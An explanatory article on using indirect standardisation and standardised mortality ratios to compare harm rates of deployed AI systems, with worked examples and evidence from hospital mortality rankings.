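# Indirect standardisation for comparing the harm rates of deployed AI systems

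## What indirect standardisation computes

Indirect standardisation is a method for judging whether a group has suffered more or fewer harms than expected given its make-up. Demographers and epidemiologists developed it to compare deaths. They take the death rate at each age in a comparison population, multiply each rate by the number of people that age in the study group, and add the results to get the group's expected deaths. The actual number of deaths divided by the expected number is the standardised mortality ratio, or SMR. A ratio of 1.2 means the group had 20% more deaths than expected. The same arithmetic works for other harms and for characteristics other than age, so it can be applied to crashes per mile driven by a robotaxi or harmful replies per conversation with a chatbot.

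Deployed AI systems differ in who uses them and for what. One chatbot may serve mostly programmers at work, and another mostly teenagers looking for company. Suppose both respond equally well to programmers and equally well to teenagers. The teenagers' chatbot will still show more harms per conversation if talking to lonely teenagers is riskier than talking about code. The usual summary figure, the crude rate, is all harms divided by all opportunities for harm, so it cannot show whether a system's rate is higher because its users are riskier to serve or because the system is worse.

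The epidemiologist Miettinen (1985), in *Crude, Adjusted, and Standardized Rates*, describes a crude rate as a weighted average of the rates in each category of people, with "latent weights of a totally ad hoc nature". The weights are the sizes of the categories in that particular population, and they can matter more than the rates. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reweights models' results on safety tests by how often users make each kind of request. Models refused requests for sexual content and for violent extremism at similar rates in the tests, but after the reweighting the estimated exposure to sexual content was about ten times higher, because users ask for it far more often.

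### Exposure and its unit

Harms are easier to count than the occasions when harm could have happened. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Exposure can be a number of conversations, automated decisions, miles driven or user-weeks (one person using a service in one week). Public databases of AI incidents mostly lack exposure data because they collect news reports. A rising count in such a database may reflect more harm per use, more use or more reporting, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out.

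Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Self-driving cars are the exception, because regulators can see both the crashes and the miles driven. Hiring is more typical: an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but employers don't have to disclose when they use AI in screening, and nobody knows how many individual decisions it affects. Researchers then use proxies, some of them only distantly related to the harm. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars (user bookmarks) on eight open-source repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, with each star losing half its weight over 24 months.

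Even with perfect logs, someone has to choose the unit. For AI in hospitals Santoro lists three candidates:

- each output of the model, whether or not a clinician ever sees it;
- each documented decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation;
- each patient encounter in which an AI system is active in any capacity.

One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same number of harms gives a much lower rate per output than per encounter.

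The unit can also decide which of two systems looks worse. For example, two invented chatbots each have a million conversations in a month. A homework chatbot has 200 harms, 10 million messages and 200,000 user-weeks, and a companion chatbot has 300 harms, 30 million messages and 400,000 user-weeks. The companion chatbot has a higher harm rate per 100,000 conversations (30 against 20), but a lower rate per 100,000 messages (1 against 2) and per 100,000 user-weeks (75 against 100). A message is the natural unit if every reply carries its own risk, while user-weeks suit a harm that builds up over a long attachment. The comparison population's rates have to be in the same unit as the system's.

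Mengesha and colleagues show how much a trend can depend on the denominator. They estimated how many conversations between US users and chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm included replies that encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The number rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Because all conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, the share that included such replies fell from 60% to about a third.

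The estimate is rough. It applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other platform, and the uncertainty model gave only a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per use was falling. The estimate also treats all conversations as equivalent regardless of the user's age, so it would not show a shift towards or away from teenagers. Adjusting for exposure alone turns a count into a crude rate, which still depends on the mix of users.

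### The two formulas

Standardisation begins by dividing exposure into strata, which are categories such as "conversations by adults in Spanish about health". The shares of a system's exposure in each stratum make up its mix. Write nᵢ for the system's exposure in stratum i, dᵢ for the harms there, and rᵢ for the reference rate, the harm rate in the same stratum of the comparison population. The observed count O is the total of the dᵢ. Then:

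Expected count: E = Σ (nᵢ × rᵢ)

SMR = O / E = O / Σ (nᵢ × rᵢ)

Direct standardisation works the other way round. It keeps the system's own rates and replaces its mix with a common one, in which stratum i has the share wᵢ:

Directly standardised rate = Σ (wᵢ × dᵢ / nᵢ)

Dividing that result by Σ (wᵢ × rᵢ), the reference population's rate on the same common mix, gives a ratio similar in form to the SMR. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, describe the two methods as having different targets, the population under study for the SMR and the standard population for the direct method.

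In a real example from Miettinen, male agricultural workers had 14,000 deaths between 1949 and 1953, a crude rate of 5.0 per 1,000 person-years. Indirect standardisation applies the national death rates at each age to the workers' own age structure, which gives about 18,800 expected deaths. The SMR is 14,000 / 18,800, or 0.74, so the workers died at about three quarters of the national rate for men of their ages.

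Both methods came out of a dispute over how to compare the health of districts. In December 1843 the sanitary reformer Edwin Chadwick proposed to the Statistical Society of London that districts be compared by average age at death. The actuary F. G. P. Neison replied at the next meeting, on 15 January 1844, that no two districts had the same distribution of ages. He proposed either applying each district's death rates to the same population, or the reverse, to "apply the same rate of mortality to different populations". Actuaries had calculated expected deaths in the previous century, but Keiding and Clayton found no evidence that Neison knew of this, and conclude that he apparently worked out both methods over Christmas. By 1851 Neison was applying the indirect method to heavy drinkers, who had 357 deaths compared with 110 expected at the general population's rates, an SMR of 3.25. William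 Farr brought the method into official statistics, using it to compare occupations in the Registrar General's annual report of 1855. In 1859 Farr took as his reference the "healthy districts" of England, those with at most 17 deaths per 1,000 people a year, so the expected count was based on death rates that the healthiest places had already achieved.

### Why the indirect method

The main practical advantage of indirect standardisation is that it needs little data from the system being judged. The numerator is a single total, and the denominator combines the system's exposure in each stratum with rates taken from elsewhere. According to Keiding and Clayton, English birth records in the early 1900s did not give mothers' ages, so statisticians studying the falling birth rate used Sweden's age-specific rates for 1891 to calculate expected births and compared them with actual births. Similarly,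 if an AI company publishes its total number of serious incidents and a breakdown of its traffic, but no breakdown of the incidents, outsiders can compute an SMR but not a directly standardised rate.

Breslow and Day (1987) warn in *Rates and Rate Standardization* that a single summary ratio is fully justified only if the system's rates stand in a roughly constant ratio to the reference rates across strata, and that nobody can check this without harm counts by stratum. A system with an SMR of 1.0 could be safer than average for adults and much more dangerous for children.

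The other advantage of indirect standardisation is stability. Breslow and Day give a fictitious group with 20 deaths, one of them in an age band (85 and over) that contains a single person. The directly standardised ratio is 1.24, but it would have been 0.78 had that person lived, because the direct method multiplies a death rate of one in one by the large number of over-85s in the standard population. The SMR would have fallen only from 0.91 to 0.87, because that person accounts for just one of the 20 observed deaths and almost none of the expected ones. Usage data for AI systems will often have a similar shape, with a great many conversations in a few strata and a handful in the rest. If a system has no exposure at all in some stratum, there is no rate for the direct method to use, and the analyst must drop the stratum or guess a rate.

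### Two systems, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. Systems A and B each have 1,000,000 conversations over the same period. Four strata cover everything their users do, and each stratum has a reference rate from a comparison population.

| Stratum | Reference rate per 100,000 conversations | A: conversations | A: expected harms | B: conversations | B: expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
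| Adults, English, practical tasks | 5 | 800,000 | 40 | 300,000 | 15 |
| Adults, English, personal advice | 50 | 150,000 | 75 | 400,000 | 200 |
| Adults, other languages, personal advice | 80 | 40,000 | 32 | 150,000 | 120 |
| Minors, personal advice | 200 | 10,000 | 20 | 150,000 | 300 |
| All | | 1,000,000 | 167 | 1,000,000 | 635 |

System A in fact had 200 harms and system B had 508. On crude rates B looks terrible, with 50.8 harms per 100,000 conversations against 20 for A, about 2.5 times as many. The SMRs point the other way:

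A: 200 / 167 = 1.20

B: 508 / 635 = 0.80

A's users suffered 33 more harms than they would have at the reference rates, and B's users suffered 127 fewer. The mix of conversations more than accounts for B's higher crude rate. B had 2.5 times as many harms as A, but if both had matched the reference rates, it would have had 635 / 167 = 3.8 times as many, because 15% of its conversations are with minors seeking advice, compared with 1% of A's.

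Chance could have produced some of this. If harms occur independently of one another, the observed count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so its standard deviation is about √O. When the comparison population is large enough to treat its rates as exact, the standard error of the SMR is:

SE = √O / E

The standard error is 14.1 / 167 = 0.085 for A and 22.5 / 635 = 0.035 for B. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 95% intervals of about 1.03 to 1.36 for A and 0.73 to 0.87 for B. Neither interval includes 1, though A's lower limit is close to it.

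This shortcut is unreliable when harms are few. Breslow and Day report 15 deaths from bladder cancer among copper smelter workers in Montana, compared with 8.33 expected from national rates, an SMR of 1.80. The shortcut gives an interval of 0.89 to 2.71, which includes 1, the value for no excess. The exact Poisson limits, 1.01 and 2.97, just exclude it. Both calculations also assume that harms occur independently, which may not hold for AI. One persistent user can generate dozens of harmful conversations, and one faulty update can affect thousands of people in an afternoon. Such clustering makes the true uncertainty wider than either interval suggests.

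Concluding that B is the safer system requires a further assumption, which *Comparisons of Exposure Groups* (Breslow and Day, 1987) states formally. Within each group, the rate in every stratum must be the same multiple of the reference rate. If this constant-ratio assumption holds, with A at 1.2 times the reference rate and B at 0.8 times, direct standardisation also ranks B as safer. Pooling the two systems' conversations gives a common mix of 55%, 27.5%, 9.5% and 8% across the strata. With that mix, the reference population would have 40.1 harms per 100,000 conversations, A about 48 and B about 32. If the assumption fails, each SMR still describes its own system's users, but the two SMRs can rank the systems in the wrong order.

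### What the ratio estimates

The expected count is the number of harms that would have occurred if this system's users had had the same conversations at the reference level of safety. The SMR therefore concerns harm among the people a system actually serves. In *On shrinkage and model extrapolation in the evaluation of clinical center performance*, a paper about hospitals, Varewyck, Goetghebeur and colleagues (2014) consider the indirect comparison particularly helpful for officials deciding where to spend money on improvement. It suits that purpose because it concerns each centre's own patients. They prefer the direct comparison when every centre is expected to be good for patients in general, because it estimates how the whole patient population would fare at each centre.

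The same division applies to AI. A regulator who wants to know whether a company's existing users are coming to avoidable harm should use the SMR. A school choosing a chatbot for its pupils, who are all minors, needs each candidate's harm rates among minors, and A's SMR of 1.20 is based mostly on adults.

Reading a ratio of 1.20 as extra harm caused by the system depends mainly on exchangeability, the condition that within a stratum, the choice of provider is unrelated to the patient's underlying risk. *Doubly Robust Nonparametric Efficient Estimation for Provider Evaluation* (Susmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) works through the hospital version. It compares the actual outcomes of one provider's patients with the outcomes they would have had if each had been reassigned at random to a provider that tends to treat similar patients. For chatbots, exchangeability would mean that English-speaking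 adults who bring personal problems to A are, on average, as vulnerable as those who bring them to the systems in the reference. If A's marketing attracts people in crisis, this unobserved difference within the stratum will raise A's SMR as if A had caused the extra harm.

The indirect ratio used by Susmann and colleagues also requires far less overlap between providers than direct standardisation, which requires every kind of patient to have some chance of ending up with every provider. The indirect ratio avoids this requirement because it does not estimate how a system would perform on users it does not have. When the reference rates come from outside, however, it needs a rate for every stratum in which the system has users. If a chatbot has many users who speak a language that no comparison system supports, there is no expected count for them.

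Two further conditions matter for AI. The strata must describe users and their needs as they were before the system influenced them. Susmann and colleagues model patients' characteristics as preceding the provider, but a chatbot can steer a request for a recipe into a conversation about the user's marriage. Harm must also be counted the same way in the numerator and in the reference rates. A company that searches its logs carefully will find more harms than one that waits for complaints, and will therefore get a higher SMR.

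The harm can also reduce exposure. Richardson, Keil and colleagues (2017), in *Observed and Expected Mortality in Cohort Studies*, followed 3,254 uranium miners on the Colorado Plateau from 1960 to 2005, and 2,428 of them died in that time. The standard method multiplies national death rates by the years the miners actually lived, which gives 1,693 expected deaths and an SMR of 1.4. But miners who died early stopped contributing years. At national death rates they would have lived longer, and more of them would have grown old and died within the study period. Allowing for that raises the expected deaths to 2,167 and lowers the ratio to 1.1. The SMR therefore overstates the ratio of deaths, though it is still a sound estimate of the ratio of death rates when risk is constant over time.

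When harms are as rare as 20 in 100,000 conversations, this correction would be trivial, even if every harmed user left immediately. The opposite distortion seems a greater danger for chatbots. A companion app that makes its users dependent on it increases its own user-weeks, which raises the expected count, so its SMR could fall as dependence grows.

### Choosing the reference

The choice of reference population determines what an SMR of 1 means. Breslow and Day note that the Montana smelter workers' excess of respiratory cancer deaths looks larger against regional rates than against national ones, because such deaths were less common in Montana, Idaho and Wyoming than in the United States as a whole. They generally prefer regional rates because these describe people living in similar conditions, but regional populations are often too small to give stable rates.

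For AI systems there are three obvious candidates for the benchmark. One is the pooled industry, where each stratum's rate is all harms divided by all exposure across every comparable system. This is the most natural benchmark for a regulator and gives the steadiest rates, but a ratio of 1 then means only that a system is typical of its industry, and the whole industry may be unsafe. The industry average also depends on the weighting. Varewyck and colleagues weight every hospital equally, while Susmann and colleagues weight hospitals by their number of patients. In a market with one giant and nine small competitors, equal weighting mostly reflects the small firms' products, while weighting by volume reflects what most people use.

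Another option is to compare A with a single named system, B. If B's rates in each stratum were public, and were 0.8 times the reference rates throughout, A's users would have had about 134 harms at B's level of safety instead of 200. A's SMR against B would be 1.50. This is a clean comparison of two systems because the observed and expected harms are both for A's users. However, it requires B's developer to publish stratum rates, which companies tend not to do. It also goes out of date quickly, because a chatbot's developer may replace the model behind it several times a year, whereas national death rates usually come in five-year blocks.

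The last candidate is people doing the same task without AI, such as human drivers, moderators or doctors. This comparison matters most for deciding whether to deploy a system at all. Outside driving, data on them are also the hardest to obtain, because few professions record harm counts and exposure in the same units as a software log. Santoro argues that in medicine, even a well-measured rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision cannot show that the AI caused them without a controlled comparison against unassisted care.

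A pooled reference has a defect of its own when one system dominates the pool. The system's harms then help to set the rates that produce its expected count. Suppose it supplies a share s of the pool's exposure in every stratum, and its harm rate is θ times everyone else's. The pooled rate is then 1 + s(θ − 1) times everyone else's, and the system's ratio is:

SMR against the pool = θ / (1 + s(θ − 1))

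A system that is twice as harmful as its competitors has an SMR of 1.90 if it makes up 5% of the pool, which is close to the true ratio of 2. Its SMR falls to 1.25 if it makes up 60% of the pool, and to 1.11 if it makes up 80%. However harmful the system becomes, its SMR can't exceed 1/s, where s is its share of the pool, so the limit for a 60% share is 1.67. Its competitors also look better than they should, because if the system is twice as harmful as they are and has 60% of the pool, they each score 0.63 for ordinary performance. Shares this large are realistic. Mengesha and colleagues put OpenAI's share of chatbot users at around 80%, falling to around 60%, over 2024 and 2025.

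In medicine this error is usually small enough to tolerate. *Risk of Alzheimer's Disease in Cancer Patients*, which compares patients in US cancer registries with a general population that itself includes cancer patients, puts the error at under 10% for breast cancer. About 5% of women aged 45 or over have had breast cancer, and at that share the error stays under 10% as long as the SMR is below 3. The error would also be tolerable for a chatbot with 5% of the pool's exposure, but not for one with 60%.

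Uneven shares also distort comparisons in a less obvious way. Greenland (1987), in *Bias in indirectly adjusted comparisons due to taking the total study population*, showed that using the whole pool as the reference can bias a comparison between SMRs even when the groups' true rates are in constant proportion. Suppose system A's rate is 1.2 times the original reference rate in every stratum, system B's is 0.8 times, and the two are pooled to form a new reference. A supplies 73% of the conversations about practical tasks, so the pooled rate there is mostly its own, and its ratio to that rate is 1.10. It supplies only 6% of the conversations with minors, where the pooled rate is mostly B's, and its ratio is 1.45. A's ratio to the reference now varies by stratum, although neither system has changed. Leaving each system out of its own reference stops it from diluting its own ratio, but gives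 every system a different reference. Rates from an outside population avoid both problems, if they are available.

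## Ranking Dutch hospitals by the ratio

The hospital standardised mortality ratio came into use in 1999, and health authorities in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands have made it a key measure of hospital quality. It is an SMR for deaths in hospital, multiplied by 100. A logistic regression, a type of statistical model, is usually used to estimate each patient's chance of dying, based on characteristics such as age, diagnosis and urgency. The sum of these chances is the hospital's expected number of deaths. Newspapers and inspectors rank hospitals by their scores, and readers would probably do the same with published SMRs for a dozen chatbots.

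### Two identical hospitals

*Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) uses two invented hospitals that treat patients equally well to show what can go wrong. Each admits 5,000 patients a year, and at both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die. The reference rates are 6% for urgent patients and 2% for non-urgent ones. The hospitals differ only in their share of urgent patients, which is 20% at hospital A and 80% at hospital B.

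| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Non-urgent patients | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Observed deaths | 30 + 160 = 190 | 120 + 40 = 160 |
| Expected deaths | 60 + 80 = 140 | 240 + 20 = 260 |
| Observed / expected × 100 | 136 | 61 |

Any given patient has the same chance of dying in either hospital, but their SMRs make A look very bad and B look excellent. A's crude rate (3.8%) is about 1.2 times B's (3.2%), while its SMR is 2.2 times B's, so adjusting for patient mix has made the comparison worse here.

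The cause is the way the SMR averages. Both hospitals have half the reference death rate for urgent patients (a ratio of 0.5) and twice the reference rate for non-urgent patients (a ratio of 2.0). A hospital's SMR is the average of its stratum ratios, with each stratum weighted by its share of that hospital's own expected deaths. Urgent patients account for 43% of A's expected deaths and 92% of B's:

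A: 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × 2.0 = 1.36

B: 0.92 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 2.0 = 0.62

Each score still correctly describes the hospital's own patients. A's patients had 50 more deaths than they would have had at the reference rates, and B's had 100 fewer. An inspector looking for avoidable deaths would be right to start with A, because it has four times as many non-urgent patients, whom both hospitals treat badly. But the scores don't show that a given patient would be safer at B.

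Smaller differences in patient mix can also change the ratio. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) gives an example in which 40% of one hospital's patients and 30% of the other's are at high risk. The two hospitals have identical death rates within each risk group, but they score 105 and 112.

### When two ratios can be compared

The statistician G. Udny Yule set out the general objection in 1934. Official reports compare many districts with one standard population, and readers then compare the districts with each other. Yule therefore wanted the ratio of two districts' indices to be a legitimate index in its own right, which requires the same weights for both districts, as Keiding and Clayton explain. Direct standardisation meets this requirement because it applies every district's rates to one common population. For two SMRs, the ratio is:

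SMR of A / SMR of B = Σ (aᵢ × ρᵢ) / Σ (bᵢ × σᵢ)

Here ρᵢ and σᵢ are the two hospitals' rates in stratum i divided by the reference rate, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of each hospital's expected deaths that fall in that stratum. Because the weights aᵢ and bᵢ differ, the result can differ from 1 even when ρᵢ and σᵢ are equal in every stratum. *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* (Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer, 2021) quotes Yule's verdict that the indirect method is "only safe for the comparison of single pairs of populations". One hospital and its reference form such a pair.

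The overall ratio can even rank a group as worse when it does better at every age. In a fictitious example that Breslow and Day adapt from Kilpatrick, one group has 100 deaths against 200 expected at ages 20 to 44 (a ratio of 0.50) and 1,600 against 800 at ages 45 to 64 (2.0). The other has 80 against 120 (0.67) and 180 against 60 (3.0). The first group has the lower ratio in both age bands but the higher overall SMR, 1.70 against 1.44, because 80% of its expected deaths are in the older band, where both groups have high ratios.

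None of this can happen under the constant-ratio assumption, because a weighted average of identical stratum ratios is the same whatever the weights. The assumption requires the hospitals' rates to be proportional to the reference rates, not just to each other. Pouw's two hospitals have identical rates, but the comparison still fails because those rates aren't proportional to the reference rates.

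The assumption is stricter than it needs to be. Breslow and Day cite a 1959 analysis in which Silcock found that the direct and indirect methods give substantially different results only when a hospital's patient mix differs from the standard one, its stratum ratios vary, and the two are correlated. For example, a hospital might have unusually many patients in the strata where its ratio is high.

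Takahashi, Okada and colleagues (2001) give the exact condition in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition of Comparability for Using Standardized Mortality Ratio*. The SMR equals the directly standardised ratio if and only if the hospital's rates are proportional to the reference rates, or the two populations become proportional when projected onto the plane that the two sets of rates span. The second condition means that if the two populations were scaled to have equal numbers of deaths at the reference rates, they would also have equal numbers at the hospital's own rates, so the differences in mix would cancel out.

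Takahashi and colleagues applied this to deaths from biliary tract cancer in the Japanese prefecture of Ibaraki. The two methods' results differed by more than 0.15 for men in three places and for women in three others. For men in Satomi, one of these places, the unevenness of the ratios, the difference in populations and the alignment between them were all unusually large.

### Five requirements for a fair score

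Roessler and colleagues list what a fair hospital score should do and check the SMR against the list. They treat death rates as known exactly, so chance does not affect their results. The results depend on whether the reference rates come from outside the hospitals being compared or from a pool that includes them.

| Requirement | Meaning | Outside rates | Pooled rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | A higher death rate in any stratum the hospital treats raises its score | Met | Not met |
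| Case-mix insensitivity | The mix of patients does not affect the score | Not met | Not met |
| Scale insensitivity | The hospital's size does not affect the score | Met | Not met |
| Equivalence | Hospitals with the same death rates in every stratum get the same score | Not met | Not met |
| Dominance | A hospital that is better in one stratum and no worse in any other gets a better score | Not met | Not met |

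The failure of dominance is the most damaging for a ranking. In their example, two hospitals each have five patients in one stratum, with a 10% death rate. In a second stratum, the first hospital has five patients with a 20% death rate and the second has fifteen with a 15% death rate, so no patient has a reason to prefer the first hospital. If the reference rate is 10% in both strata, the SMRs are 1.50 and 1.38, which correctly ranks the second hospital higher. If the reference rate in the first stratum is 20% instead, the SMRs are 1.00 and 1.10, and the first hospital ranks higher although neither hospital has changed. Half of the first hospital's patients are in that stratum, compared with a quarter of the second's, so the higher reference rate lowers its SMR more.

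Pooled rates can also make a hospital's SMR fall when more of its patients die. In another example from Roessler and colleagues, one hospital treats 80 of the 100 patients in a stratum. If the death rate among those 80 rises from 10% to 50%, the hospital's SMR falls from 1.32 to 1.28. The extra deaths raise the pooled rate, and so increase the hospital's expected deaths by a larger percentage than its observed deaths. This happens whenever a hospital's SMR is greater than 1 divided by its share of the stratum, which is 1.25 here. Specialised hospitals are the most exposed, as a chatbot would be if it were almost the only one serving speakers of some language. Roessler and colleagues recommend using outside rates wherever possible, especially when a few large or specialised providers dominate.

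Some of these requirements make sense only for a ranking. A measure of the harm to a hospital's own patients ought to depend on who those patients are, so it shouldn't be insensitive to case mix. Roessler and colleagues also use only invented data, which can't show how much the problem affects real rankings.

### The evidence from 61 hospitals

Pouw and colleagues looked for the problem in Dutch records. At the time, the Dutch ratio used a separate regression for each of 50 groups of diagnoses that together accounted for 80% of deaths in hospital. The data covered about 4 million admissions between 2003 and 2009. In 2009 the scores of the 61 hospitals in the analysis ranged from 68 to 132.

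For each diagnosis group, the researchers tested whether the effect of urgency on the risk of death differed between hospitals. Such a difference, called an interaction, breaks the constant-ratio assumption. They found interactions in 19 of the 50 groups, whereas chance alone would produce them in two or three. They also found interactions in seven groups for comorbidity, meaning the illnesses a patient has besides the main diagnosis.

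The assumption was therefore false, but the effect on the scores was small. The researchers gave every hospital the average Dutch share of urgent patients, but kept its own observed and expected death rates for urgent and non-urgent patients. The scores changed by 0.72 points on average, with changes ranging from −2.6% (from 110 to 107) to +5.5% (from 79 to 83). The five best and five worst hospitals stayed the same, though some swapped places. No hospital moved between the categories "significantly better than expected", "significantly worse than expected" and "neither".

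The hospitals' similar mixes probably explain most of this. The urgent share ranged from 38% to 76%, but half of the hospitals were between 60% and 68%. Even with the extreme death rates of the two invented hospitals, hospitals with urgent shares of 60% and 68% would score 77 and 70, much closer together than 136 and 61.

Pouw and colleagues then tried other mixes, including those of individual hospitals, and repeated everything for comorbidity. The table shows how many of the 61 hospitals changed category.

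| New mix for each hospital | Changing the urgent share | Changing comorbidity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 61 hospitals | 0 | 8 |
| Its own average over 2006–2009 | 0 | 3 |
| Its own mix in any one earlier year | 2 | 3 |
| The mix of any one other hospital | 10 | 35 |

Comorbidity mattered more than urgency because it varied more between hospitals. With the average comorbidity mix, one hospital's score rose from 95 to 123, and it fell from 23rd place to 57th. The last row is the strictest test, since it counts a hospital if any of the 60 other mixes would have changed its category. Some of those hospitals were already within two points of a category boundary (7 of the 10 for urgency and 13 of the 35 for comorbidity). But for 25 of the 35, the mixes of more than five other hospitals would each have changed the category.

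The Dutch result is reassuring about general hospitals in one small country. It is much less reassuring about AI systems, because their users can differ as much as programmers differ from lonely teenagers. The swaps between individual hospitals are therefore the better guide for AI systems. Pouw and colleagues also changed only one of the model's nine patient characteristics at a time, and differences in several at once could distort the scores more.

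### When hospitals record patients differently

An interaction between hospital and urgency may mean that some hospitals are better at emergencies, as Pouw and colleagues suspected of trauma centres, or that hospitals define "urgent" differently. The constant risk fallacy is the assumption that a recorded risk factor carries the same risk everywhere, and it can make an adjusted comparison worse than a crude one.

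In an invented example, two hospitals each admit 1,000 patients, 300 of whom have a serious second illness. At each hospital, 10% of those 300 patients and 2% of the other 700 die, a total of 44 deaths. The reference rates are also 10% and 2%. One hospital records every second illness, so it has 44 expected deaths and scores 100. The other records only half of them, so its expected count is 150 × 10% + 850 × 2% = 32, and it scores 138. The patients, the care and the crude rates are identical, so the adjustment created the whole difference between the scores.

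Direct standardisation would not fix this. In the hospital with poor records, the 850 patients without a recorded second illness include 150 who have one, so the group's death rate is 3.4% instead of 2%. Applying the hospital's rates to the true mix of 30% with a second illness and 70% without still gives a score of 122. The poor records would also show up as an interaction in a test like Pouw's, because the hospital's ratio is 1.0 for patients with a recorded second illness and 1.7 for the rest.

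*Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* (2011) describes an English study by Mohammed and colleagues that found considerable interactions of this kind for comorbidity and type of admission. Differences in coding and admission practices could explain these interactions even if the quality of care were the same. Readmission may cause a similar problem, because each admission adds to a hospital's expected deaths but a patient can die only once. An admission may therefore carry a different risk at a hospital that often readmits the same people.

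*Monitoring mortality*, a reply to Mohammed and colleagues, accepts that poor coding affects the ratios but argues that the size of the effect is what matters, and that their hypothetical example was extreme and artificial. That is a fair objection to any invented example, including the one above, but changes in recording have also moved real published scores a long way. Scott (2015), in *Where Does Risk-Adjusted Mortality Fit Into a Safety Measurement Program?*, reports that some Canadian hospitals went from well above 100 to well below it within 12 months by recoding patients as palliative, with no change in care. At Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust that became the subject of a public inquiry into poor care, the ratio fell from 127 to 90. Most of the fall came during the inquiry, through changes in coding and in which patients counted, before the trust had completed any substantial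 remedial work.

Hospitals must also distinguish the illnesses that patients arrive with from those they develop on the ward. If a hospital causes an infection but records it as a pre-existing condition, its expected deaths go up and its score improves. An AI company would create the same problem if it used its own system's behaviour to categorise conversations.

One remedy is to adjust for measurements instead of labels. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* (2013) presents a model of this type and gives the example of two identical unconscious stroke patients, one labelled with a stroke and the other with syncope (fainting). Adjusting for the label could increase the bias, but the patients' blood test results would not normally differ.

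Bad records do not consistently favour either method. Breslow and Day cite official British figures on police officers, firefighters, pilots and soldiers, who generally retired before 55 and took other work. Death registrations often gave their main occupation instead of their last one, which inflated the apparent death rate at ages 55 to 64. The direct method gave this false rate heavy weight because more than 60% of deaths in the standard population occurred at those ages. The SMR gave it less weight because few men of that age were still in those jobs.

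### Funnel plots

A league table gives every hospital a rank, even when chance could account for the differences. A funnel plot avoids this by plotting each hospital's score against its expected deaths, with limits around 100 that narrow as the expected count grows. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution and the reference rates are exact, the 95% limits are approximately:

100 × (1 ± 1.96 / √E)

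A hospital with 100 expected deaths should score between about 80 and 120 if its true ratio is 100, and one with 1,000 should score between 94 and 106. The plot compares each hospital only with the reference, which is the kind of comparison Yule considered safe. Readers can still misuse it by comparing the points with each other. Pouw's invented hospitals A and B have identical death rates, yet A would fall above the limits and B below them.

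In the Dutch funnel plot for 2009, 15 of the 61 hospitals were below the limits and seven were above. About three would fall outside by chance alone. Scores that vary more than expected by chance are called overdispersed. Keiding and Clayton trace the idea to the German statistician Lexis, who in 1876 compared the observed variance of a series of rates with the variance expected by chance. The extra variation can come from real differences in care, but also from missing risk factors and uneven coding.

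Analysts commonly respond by widening the limits. If the observed variance is four times what chance predicts, they double the distance of each limit from 100, so a hospital with 1,000 expected deaths has limits of about 88 and 112. This reduces false alarms, but it treats all the excess variation as noise, including any that reflects bad care. If safety varied greatly between an industry's products, the limits would be wide and few products would be outliers. Analysts can also compare more similar patients. *Variations and inter-relationship in outcome from emergency admissions in England* (2014) included only bowel cancer patients who had surgery, which left out most of those who needed only palliative care. It supports earlier findings that restricting SMRs to certain conditions reduces overdispersion.

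A ratio outside the limits is still weak evidence of unsafe care. Scott cites a review of English hospital records in which problems in care accounted for about 5% of deaths. Scott also cites a modelling study, which estimated that only eight of 100 hospitals with above-average adjusted mortality would really be less safe than average, and that ten of 11 unsafe hospitals would have average or better scores. A count of a chatbot's harmful replies may be easier to interpret, because the chatbot wrote them. A count of suicides among its users would have much the same weakness as a count of hospital deaths.

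### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to compare hospitals with similar mixes of patients. Pouw and colleagues suggest grouping small regional, large teaching and academic hospitals separately. The Netherlands has kept the ratio, and Statistics Netherlands' *HSMR 2024 Methodological Report* describes a version for 2022 to 2024 with 158 regressions. Publishing more detail also helps. The agency's *HSMR-rapport 2022-2024* for the university hospital in Groningen includes separate SMRs for groups of diagnoses and patients, so the hospital can see whether its results differ widely between groups.

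When there are many patient characteristics, direct standardisation lacks data for some combinations of them. Nicholl and colleagues used records of 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals, with more than 5,000 combinations of characteristics, and every hospital had some combinations with no patients. Leaving those combinations out can badly distort the comparison. In their example, a hospital that admits no children has death rates 20% higher than another hospital's for both adults and the elderly. Its directly standardised rate is 20% lower, because children make up a quarter of the standard population and the calculation counts no deaths among them. Rescaling the remaining weights makes its rate 7% higher than the other hospital's, which is still too low.

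George, Ročková and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, fill the gaps with a model. They studied Hospital Compare, a website on which Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, publishes death rates after heart attacks. Their model predicts the risk of death for every patient in the national data as if hospital *h* had treated them all:

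Directly standardised rate of *h* = (1/N) × Σ pₕ(xⱼ)

N is the number of patients nationally, and pₕ(xⱼ) is the predicted risk at hospital *h* for a patient with characteristics xⱼ. Every hospital's rate is then calculated over the same patients. But the indirectly standardised rates from the improved models still varied with the patient mix, especially at small hospitals.

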